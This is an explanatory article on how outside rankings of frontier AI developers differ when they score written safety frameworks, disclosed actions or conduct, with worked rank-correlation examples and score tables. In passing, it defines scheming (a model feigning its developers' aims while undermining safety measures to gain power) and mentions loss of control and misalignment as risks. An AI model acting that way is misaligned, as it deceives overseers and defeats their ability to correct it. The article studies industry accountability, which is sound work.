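# How rankings of frontier AI developers change when conduct counts for more than written policy

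## What safety rankings of AI developers measure

Safety rankings of AI developers are outside assessments that compare how the companies building the most capable AI models handle the dangers of their products. They focus mostly on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Nonprofits, individual researchers and commercial testing firms all produce these rankings. Their rankings often differ, partly because some grade what a company has written about its intentions, while others grade what the company did or how its models behave in tests.

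### The companies and the audience

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear on most of the lists, usually with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (renamed SpaceXAI in 2026). The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, covers these five and adds three Chinese developers (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI) and the French company Mistral. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, covers the same five and adds Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Any comparison of the two lists therefore rests on the five companies they share.

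Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use such assessments to check whether a company's policy meets legal requirements, investors to judge their exposure, businesses that build on a model to see what liabilities they might inherit, and campaigners to support their campaigns. The companies themselves may respond, particularly where reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. Most people learn about the rankings from the press. *TIME*, *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times* covered earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, and Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reported the companies' grades and changes in rank in the July 2026 edition.

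Readers of safety rankings want to know different things. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), aims its safety index at people choosing a model for a particular use, who want to know how a product on sale today will behave. A regulator may care more about whether the company will act responsibly with a model that does not exist yet, so a ranking that serves the buyer well can be a poor guide for the regulator.

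### Safety frameworks and the law

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling and colleagues add to the definition that the document should also justify why the practices it describes keep risk at an acceptable level.

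Most frameworks center on an if-then rule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, the research organization that introduced the idea in 2023, sets out the usual steps. The company defines a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must tighten its protections against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and against misuse by customers. If the protections fall short, the company halts deployment, and in some frameworks development as well. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk.

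Developers' safety frameworks differ enough for raters to grade them. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all described deployment safeguards, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The larger push came in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the British and South Korean governments, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Under the summit's closing statement, published by the UK government as *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Only four companies had published frameworks when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* appeared in September 2024. The number more than doubled in 2025,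 reaching at least twelve by November, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*.

The Seoul commitments probably account for much of that growth, though not for the frameworks that came before them. They carried no penalty for signatories that failed to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not published one by the time of their study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

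Lawmakers have since built on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes large developers as those with revenue of $500 million or more. Because the law requires compliance, a company that breaks its own published policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

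New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it meets them by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also give their framework to the EU AI Office, which is a regulator, so an outside rater may not see the full text.

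These laws complicate the rater's job in two ways. First, a company may now have more than one document to grade. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so Stelling and colleagues had to choose between it and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they judged more comprehensive and used. Second, where the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, a rater learns little from a framework's existence and can grade only its content and whether the company follows it.

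### Written policy, disclosed action and conduct record

A written-policy score rates a developer only on its published policies. If a developer promises in its framework to publish each new model's biological-weapons test results on the day of release, a rater can give credit for that promise at once, even if no model exists yet.

The developer releases a model on March 1 and posts the test results on April 12. The posted results are a disclosed action, meaning something the developer did that outsiders know about mainly because the developer reported it. A rater who collects such actions will record that the developer ran the tests and published the results, and will give it credit again.

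A third rater compares the dates and deducts marks because the test results came six weeks late. During that time, customers were using a model whose test results nobody outside the company had seen. The delay goes into the developer's conduct record, which is evidence of what a developer or its products did, including incidents, lawsuits, treatment of staff, and promises kept or broken.

A developer that promises in one sentence to publish its results on time, then publishes them late, earns credit for written policy and for disclosed action but a penalty for conduct. None of these ratings is a mistake. A rival that promised nothing and published its results on release day would rank below the first developer on written policy, level with it on disclosed action, and above it on conduct.

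The example also shows a problem with scoring conduct. The rival's record is clean partly because it had no promise to break. A rater who counts only broken promises will favor companies that make no promises. The remedy is to judge every company by the same standard, such as whether it publishes results on release day, even if it never promised to.

In practice, the line between disclosed action and conduct depends largely on who supplies the evidence. System cards, the reports on abilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish with their models, are typical disclosed actions, and the developer decides what goes into them. Evidence for the conduct record often comes from sources the developer does not control, such as journalists, courts and former employees. Developers also do not control model tests, in which an outside evaluator gives models from several developers the same tasks.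 These tests belong with the evidence on conduct because they show what a company's products do, but they provide little evidence of how the company treats its staff or whether it keeps its word.

### Six instruments

The instruments compared below differ mainly in which of these kinds of evidence they use. Two are the SaferAI study and the Future of Life Institute's index. A third is AI Lab Watch, a website whose current scorecard Stein-Perlman (2025) announced in May 2025 in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. A fourth is a study that scored companies on their voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The last two are model tests, one run by Artificial Analysis and the other, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the security company Gray Swan.

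| Instrument | Material behind the score | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's framework scores (Stelling and colleagues) | The text of published safety frameworks and no other documents | Written policy |
| AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman) | Public information on companies' safety measures; no updates since September 2025 | Mostly disclosed action |
| Study of White House commitments | Companies' public disclosures about what they did under the commitments | Disclosed action |
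| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Public documents, benchmark results and companies' answers to a survey | All three, combined by a panel |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Behavior of models on the company's own private tests | Model test |
| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Models' refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Model test |

None of the assessments covered here is based only on developers' conduct. Incidents, lawsuits and broken promises count toward a ranking only when a broader index includes them or someone compiles them separately.

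### Comparing one order with another

Scores from different instruments are hard to compare. SaferAI gives percentages of an ideal. The Future of Life Institute gives letter grades, which it converts to numbers from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Gray Swan reports how often something went wrong, so lower is better. Even within one instrument, a number's meaning can be unclear. One reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's announcement asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers but called them much better than nothing, and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information.

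The order of the companies, however, can be compared across scales. The usual measure of how closely two orders agree is a rank correlation. The one used here, Spearman's coefficient, runs from 1 for the same order to -1 for the exact reverse. In an invented example, four companies each have a written-policy score out of 100, and three raters judge their conduct. Raters A and B also score out of 100, while rater C gives letter grades.

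| Company | Written policy | Conduct, rater A | Conduct, rater B | Conduct, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 45 | 43 | C |
| Birch | 60 | 43 | 45 | F |
| Cedar | 40 | 12 | 12 | F |
| Elm | 20 | 10 | 10 | F |
| Rank correlation with written policy | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

The coefficient uses each company's two ranks instead of its scores. If *S* is the sum of the squared differences between those ranks, the coefficient for *n* companies with no ties is 1 − 6*S*/[*n*(*n*² − 1)]. For four companies, this simplifies to 1 − *S*/10.

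Rater A is far harsher than the written-policy rater. Ash loses 35 points, Cedar loses 28, and the average drops from 50 to 27.5. The order is still Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. The order alone therefore doesn't show the effect of counting conduct, which cut Ash's lead over Birch from 20 points to 2.

Rater B differs from rater A by two points on Ash and two on Birch, which is enough to swap the two companies. Each is now one place away from its written-policy position, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation falls to 0.8. This small change in scores altered the order although a much larger one had not, so a comparison of rankings needs the gaps between companies' scores as well as their places.

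Rater C fails three companies, Birch, Cedar and Elm. Tied companies share the average of the places they occupy, so these three, in second, third and fourth, each get 3. The shortcut formula is exact only without ties, so the coefficient here is calculated as the ordinary correlation between the two columns of places, which is 0.77. It is below 1, even though no company has overtaken another, because rater C ties companies that the written-policy score separates. If rater C had failed all four, the coefficient would be undefined because there would be no order to compare.

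Ties like these arise in practice when raters use letter grades, because any number of companies can get the same grade. The small number of companies being ranked is a bigger problem. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, and any given order has a correlation of 0.8 or more with four of them, including itself, so two random rankings would agree that closely one time in six. With five companies, as in the overlap between SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's index, two random rankings have a one in 24 chance of a correlation of 0.9 or more. If two rankings of five companies are identical, swapping two neighbors in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and moving the leader to the bottom lowers it to 0.

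The coefficient also does not depend on where in the table a swap happens. With five companies, it is 0.9 whether the first and second change places or the fourth and fifth do, though few readers of a safety ranking would regard those swaps as equally important.

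## The case for ranking developers on written policy

No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks address, so raters cannot compare developers on that record. Aviation and nuclear power became safer as engineers learned from failures and accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that this may not work for AI, because a biological weapon built with AI's help could spread around the world, and a loss of control over AI systems could be irreversible. If the lessons of the first accident may come too late, raters need evidence from before it happens, and published policy is one of the few kinds available.

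A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If one developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a 0.1% risk, the riskier one still has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, against 99.5% for the safer one. Someone who sees two clean records therefore learns almost nothing about which developer is riskier.

The policies of two such companies could differ clearly from the first day. In SaferAI's study, only Anthropic's framework set the timing of tests both by the calendar and by growth in computing power, while seven of the twelve companies wrote little or nothing about timing. An employee or a regulator can hold a company to a schedule, but a missed test is much harder to catch if the company never scheduled it.

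This argument is strongest for the rarest and worst disasters, because smaller harms and near misses leave a record. A policy also helps predict what a company will do only if the company follows it, which the text alone cannot show.

### Fairness, law and public pressure

Grading a single type of document makes the comparison fairer. Companies differ greatly in how much they publish, and a rater who credits every research paper and system card will tend to favor the larger ones. SaferAI counted such material in its first ratings and then stopped. Raters must also decide whether old research still counts. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues described how testers looked for unexpected problems by holding open-ended conversations with an AI assistant. Stelling and colleagues give a developer no credit for such research if its current framework never mentions the practice, because they want to score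 what a company has committed to keep doing.

Anyone can also check a mark given to a written policy by opening the document and looking for what the grader said was missing. SaferAI publishes its reasons for every mark. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research center, scored six companies' policies in 2023 against 42 practices from a UK government paper. It let readers enter their own marks in a spreadsheet and see how the totals changed.

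METR points out, though, that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasize risks in particular domains, while others concentrate on catastrophic risks. Cohere came last in SaferAI's study with 8%, perhaps partly because it wrote a different kind of document.

Raters have another reason to read the wording closely, because it affects what the state can enforce. Under California's SB 53, the state can enforce a large developer's statement that it "will" commission an outside test, but there is almost nothing to enforce if the developer writes that it "may" do so. A score that rewards firm wording therefore also roughly measures how far a company can be legally held to its policy.

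The penalties are small, however. Even for the smallest companies the law covers, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies may also be tempted to replace "will" with "may" to avoid fines, which would make their policies worse.

Supporters of policy ratings expect public scores to encourage developers to improve. The Leverhulme researchers hoped that their comparison would encourage a "race to the top". When SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that they would fill a gap until governments made such assessments. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 51%. The median score is 18%, so the difficulty of the subject cannot fully explain the low marks.

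There is little evidence that the pressure works. SaferAI's score for Meta rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). But between the two ratings, SaferAI changed its method, and Meta published a framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their commitments after the ratings became public, in August and September 2025 respectively.

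### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's study appeared in December 2025, with a revision in March 2026. It covers the twelve companies that kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework, and it uses the documents as they stood in October 2025. The scorers read each framework against 65 criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

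- **Risk identification** covers whether the company lists the known dangers, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm. SaferAI calls this last task risk modeling.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers whether the company states how much risk it will accept and turns that limit into thresholds, both for dangerous abilities and for the strength of its safeguards.
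- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves: security for the model's weights, barriers to misuse, protection against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process, and what the company tells outsiders.

A framework gets one of seven marks on each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that merely acknowledges it gets 10%. Adequate information with important gaps gets 50%, and an exemplary treatment gets 100%. The steps are wider in the middle because the authors think middling treatments are harder to tell apart.

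The scorers then take weighted averages, first within small clusters of related criteria and then within each group. For a few criteria, they take the higher of two scores instead, so a company with a strong outside check does not lose points for a weak internal one.

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team discussed them until little disagreement remained. This process helps keep scores consistent across companies, but it also hides how much two scorers working separately would have differed.

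Policies score higher when their commitments are firm rather than optional. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that its safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. The September 2025 version changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the company's score for monitoring its safeguards fell. xAI lost marks on several criteria after replacing "would" with "may". Google DeepMind also lost marks for a new clause that lets it weigh a model's added risk against the risk that competitors' models already pose.

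Whether these deductions are fair depends on the purpose of a framework. An optional promise means little if the framework is a public commitment, but some flexibility is sensible if a company is using it to work out methods for dangers that nobody yet understands, because a rigid rule could turn out to be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues recognize both purposes and find that today's frameworks suit experimentation better than public accountability. They still grade frameworks on what accountability requires, so a company that treats its framework as a working document will score poorly.

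### One criterion, from text to total

A company can meet criterion 2.1.1.1 by stating in words, for every type of risk, the most harm it is willing to accept. For biological weapons the limit might be a number of deaths, and for cyberattacks an amount of economic damage.

Meta gets 75%, the highest mark, because its framework describes the catastrophic outcomes Meta must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI gets 50% because it sets a limit for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind gets 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and declines to set any limit for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

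The criterion behind these marks makes up about 2.3% of a company's total score (⅓ × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25). It is one of three equally weighted criteria for how well a company defines its tolerance for risk. The other two require probabilities, and no company scored above 10% on either. Together the three make up 80% of a cluster on risk tolerance. That cluster makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which makes up 25% of the total. Meta's 75% on the criterion therefore adds 1.75 points to its total, and Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.23.

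### The order of the companies

The table gives the scores of the eight highest companies as percentages.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
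| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored well above the other developers. OpenAI is nine points ahead of G42, while G42 is eight points ahead of xAI, which ranks five places below it. NVIDIA scored about the same as xAI, and Magic, Naver and Cohere scored between 8% and 11%.

Anthropic's first place depends on governance. OpenAI is ahead on identification and analysis, and Anthropic leads by only three points on treatment but by 14 on governance. Anthropic's framework created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions, and let staff report policy breaches anonymously. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the other groups sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

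Governance also explains G42's surprising third place. The company, which is based in the United Arab Emirates and wrote its framework with SaferAI's help, earned 90% for a management committee on AI risk and 90% for annual external audits. It averages 20% on the other three groups, below Meta and Google DeepMind, which both average 23%.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and the value of a point

Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind to Meta's explicit risk modeling and Google DeepMind's discretionary wording. Meta scores 41% on risk modeling, and Google DeepMind scores 13%. Meta has described how it develops scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and its thresholds refer to those scenarios. But Google DeepMind scores 43% on covering known dangers, compared with Meta's 18%, so the two companies are only one point apart on risk identification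 overall.

Google DeepMind leads by seven points on treatment, partly because it has described its protections for model weights and against misuse more fully. Meta makes up the difference with leads of six points on analysis and four on governance. Discretionary wording lowers Google DeepMind's scores most in those two groups. For example, the earlier version of its framework named three councils that could review safety decisions, but the version that SaferAI scored refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

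Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to show that its policy is better. Meta gains 1.5 points on Google DeepMind from the criterion worked through above, more than its whole lead. If the scorers had marked Meta's statement of acceptable harm two steps lower, at 25%, and left the other 64 marks unchanged, Meta would have lost about 1.2 points and probably its lead.

SaferAI's own revisions moved the scores by similar amounts. The study's appendix still lists older totals of 22% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind, a gap that has since halved to one point. On analysis and evaluation, Meta's lead is 12 points in the appendix and six in the main text.

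Marks for a single topic can change much more. An earlier table on the Future of Life Institute's website, with the same headings, gave Meta 69% for risk modeling, 28 points more than in the later study. Stelling and colleagues mention only two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, that revised their frameworks during the study, so stricter marking probably explains most of Meta's fall. Google DeepMind's mark for covering known dangers rose from 18% to 43%. As a result, Meta's lead on risk identification shrank from 16 points to one. Both sets of marks put Meta ahead on risk modeling, so that finding is more reliable than the order of the two totals.

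The same caution applies at the top of the ranking, where Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, because Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI scored. The February 2026 rewrite dropped Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI had given Anthropic 50% for its policy on halting development, a criterion with 3.25% of the total weight, which added 1.6 points to Anthropic's score. Losing all 1.6 points would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI if nothing else had changed. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, also has sections on risk reports and their external review, and these might earn points that the older text did not.

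The closest match among newer grades is the safety-frameworks part of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which uses the same four groups. Its panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. This is the same order as SaferAI's except that Google DeepMind and Meta have swapped places, so the rank correlation is 0.9. The swap could reflect newer frameworks or different judges. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because the institute has used SaferAI's ratings as evidence for this part of its index.

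### Limits of the scores

The study scores whether a framework includes a practice, not how good the practice is. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for external audits, though the outside review it had committed to about once a year would check only whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the procedures had made its models safer.

News coverage can obscure this limit. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, but the scorers had only the text of the frameworks. The mistake is easy to make because SaferAI's own scale describes the top mark as exemplary "implementation".

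Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the method can underrate a company that manages risk carefully but writes little about it. They see few good reasons to keep plans private unless the plans are sensitive, and they suspect that gaps in a framework often reflect gaps inside the company. Some companies with small safety teams outscored companies with larger ones. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a team without the influence to shape public commitments may also lack influence over decisions about risk. That is plausible, but the cause could also be a company's lawyers, who may resist adding promises that the company could break.

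The method can also overrate companies with poor follow-through. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. xAI still scores 75% on the criterion for telling the public about its risks. The researchers accept that rating promises could encourage "safetywashing", in which a company gains a reputation for safety without doing the work. They argue that commitments are a starting point, and that outsiders need a stated promise before they can hold a company to it.

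This worry is more serious because, on 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which the study treats as the leaders in capability. Stelling and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The leaders may have something to learn from G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Companies with less capable models may also face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes an ambitious policy easy to publish. Stelling and colleagues suggest that researchers compare the strength of companies' commitments with their documented practice.

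## The case for ranking developers on their actions

Raters who prefer to score actions point to the gap between what companies promise and what they do. They argue that a promise is easy to make and can be withdrawn later, and that even a kept promise to test a model does not show that anyone ran the tests well.

The White House commitments show how easy promises can be to make. In 2023, fifteen companies made promises that included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on their models' limitations. Apple joined them in 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments, with no penalty for breaking them, so a rater who read only the promises would have to rank the companies equally. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence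 of what the companies had done and gave them scores from 13% to 83%. They warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

Companies also take promises back. Axios reported in July 2026, citing the Future of Life Institute's findings, that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. The first recommendation to Anthropic in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is to reverse its retreat from its promise to pause. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final framework, published the next month, omitted them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, blames the system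 rather than negligent people. Companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, and any company that slows down loses ground to competitors that do not.

### Tests that companies ran badly

In mid-2025, Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained how the published results of their tests for dangerous abilities led them to conclude that their models were safe enough to release. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit. OpenAI still judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, and did not say what result would have changed that judgment.

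Companies can also underestimate a model's abilities by testing it under poor conditions, for example without tools that real users would give it or with only one attempt at each task. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable.

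Meta's case is the hardest to reconcile with a score based on written policy. When other researchers reran some of its cyber tests with better methods, the result on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's tests had not been good enough to rule them out. Meta has the highest mark of any company for risk modeling in SaferAI's study, and a reader could not have found the problem in the text of its framework.

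A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) similarly complained that companies usually left out the reasoning connecting a test to a risk. This criticism also applies to some action-based scores, because a rater who gives credit for any reported test will reward bad tests along with good ones.

Most people who hold this view still see some use in promises. In an AI Lab Watch post on commitments, Stein-Perlman argues that a company that identifies a good practice should adopt it, announce it and, where relevant, show that it is following it. Announcing the practice makes the company more likely to keep it up and may lead competitors to copy it. Where a measure is costly and would achieve little if only one company took it, Stein-Perlman recommends promising to act if all the other leading developers give assurances that they will too.

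### AI Lab Watch

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions that would reduce extreme risks from AI and searched public information for signs that each company was taking them. In May 2025, Stein-Perlman replaced the 2024 scorecard with one written from scratch, and stopped updating the site that September. The criteria fall into seven categories, each weighted by its importance for safety and by how much its criteria reveal about a company. The table gives the scores as of July 13, 2025, in percent.

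| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preventing scheming | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Preventing misuse | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
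| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **27** | **21** | **17** | **5** | **3** | **1** |

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to be ready to catch such models, especially when staff use them internally before release. Extreme security means protecting weights and code well enough to withstand the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. These categories and planning together carry 39% of the weight and cover preparation for dangers that Stein-Perlman expected from more capable models. The scorecard therefore measures preparation as well as past actions. For example, a company can gain credit under planning by working out what it would do if dangerous abilities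 appeared soon.

Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by about six points, of which four come from risk assessment. Google DeepMind leads OpenAI by 3.6 points, for different reasons. It gains 2.7 points on OpenAI from safety research (a 19-point difference weighted at 14%), 1.6 from planning, 1.3 from preventing scheming and 0.6 from security. OpenAI gains 2.4 points in other areas, mostly by sharing more information about risks and doing better on risk assessment.

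Meta and xAI each have a 1, a 2, a 28 and four zeros across the seven categories, but in a different arrangement. Meta's 28 is for safety research, which has a weight of 14%, and xAI's is for sharing information on risks, which has a weight of 8%. Meta ranks above xAI only because Stein-Perlman gave research more weight, and the two companies would tie if all seven categories counted equally. The site describes its marks and weights as largely judgment calls.

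### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues took phrases word for word from the eight commitments and turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on testing, for example, became three: whether a company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the testing covers all the risks the White House named. The researchers gathered what the sixteen companies had published up to the end of 2024, first by hand and then with an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

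OpenAI came first and Apple last, and the average score was 53%. xAI is missing because it did not sign the commitments. Google's score is for the whole company, not just Google DeepMind.

| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Indicators met without "society's greatest challenges", of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 23 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 24 |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 21 |
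| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 18 |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | 4 |

The last column leaves out the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges, which covers working on problems such as climate change and cancer, training students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. These activities may be worthwhile, but they have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. OpenAI met two of the three indicators for this commitment and Anthropic met none. On the other 27 indicators, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one.

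A lead of one indicator means little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 marks, or about seven per company. Some of the published figures also conflict. The text lists Palantir among the companies with no credit for protecting model weights, while the results table gives it full credit. The study is better evidence for larger gaps, such as the one between Google and Meta, though even that gap is only three indicators. Meta met none of the three indicators on protecting model weights, perhaps partly because the commitment concerns unreleased weights and Meta made the weights of its main models public.

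Companies did much better on some promises than on others. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk that the White House named. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but often only because they made no models that produce either.

### The same five companies in two orders

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's study both cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table ranks only these five and compares SaferAI's written-policy scores with AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores, which are based mostly on disclosed actions.

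| Company | Written-policy score | Place | Disclosed-action score | Place | Difference in places | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 27% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 17% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 5% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 21% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 3% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic stays first and xAI stays last. Google DeepMind rises from fourth to second, which pushes OpenAI and Meta down one place each. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24), or 0.7. Two random orders of five companies would agree at least this closely about 12% of the time, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the two raters are measuring something in common.

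Microsoft also appears on both lists. With it included, the correlation is 0.81, and xAI and Microsoft tie for last place on AI Lab Watch at 3%.

The coefficient depends heavily on SaferAI's one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind had been one point ahead instead, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have changed places between the two lists, and the coefficient would have been 0.9. The lists disagree more substantially about OpenAI, which SaferAI puts 13 points ahead of Google DeepMind and AI Lab Watch puts four points behind it.

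The scores change much more than the order. Meta drops only one place, but its score falls from 62% of Anthropic's (21 divided by 34) to 19% (5 divided by 27). Because the published scores are rounded, the second figure could be anywhere from 16% to 21%, still far below 62%. xAI falls from 47% of Anthropic's score to 11% without changing place. OpenAI nearly matches Anthropic on written policy, at 97%, but drops to 63%. Only Google DeepMind gains, from 59% to 78%.

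Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind to their own focus on explicit commitments. Other assessments also count research and system cards, they write, so the rankings complement each other rather than conflict. Counting research explains much of Google DeepMind's rise. If AI Lab Watch dropped its research category and scaled up the other weights to total 100%, Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI would shrink from nearly four points to about one.

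Research does not explain Meta's fall, though, because it supplies about 85% of Meta's points on AI Lab Watch. Without it, Meta would score less than 1% and drop below xAI. Meta's framework had some of the industry's most explicit threat scenarios, but Stein-Perlman found almost no public evidence that Meta did the risk assessment such scenarios are meant to guide.

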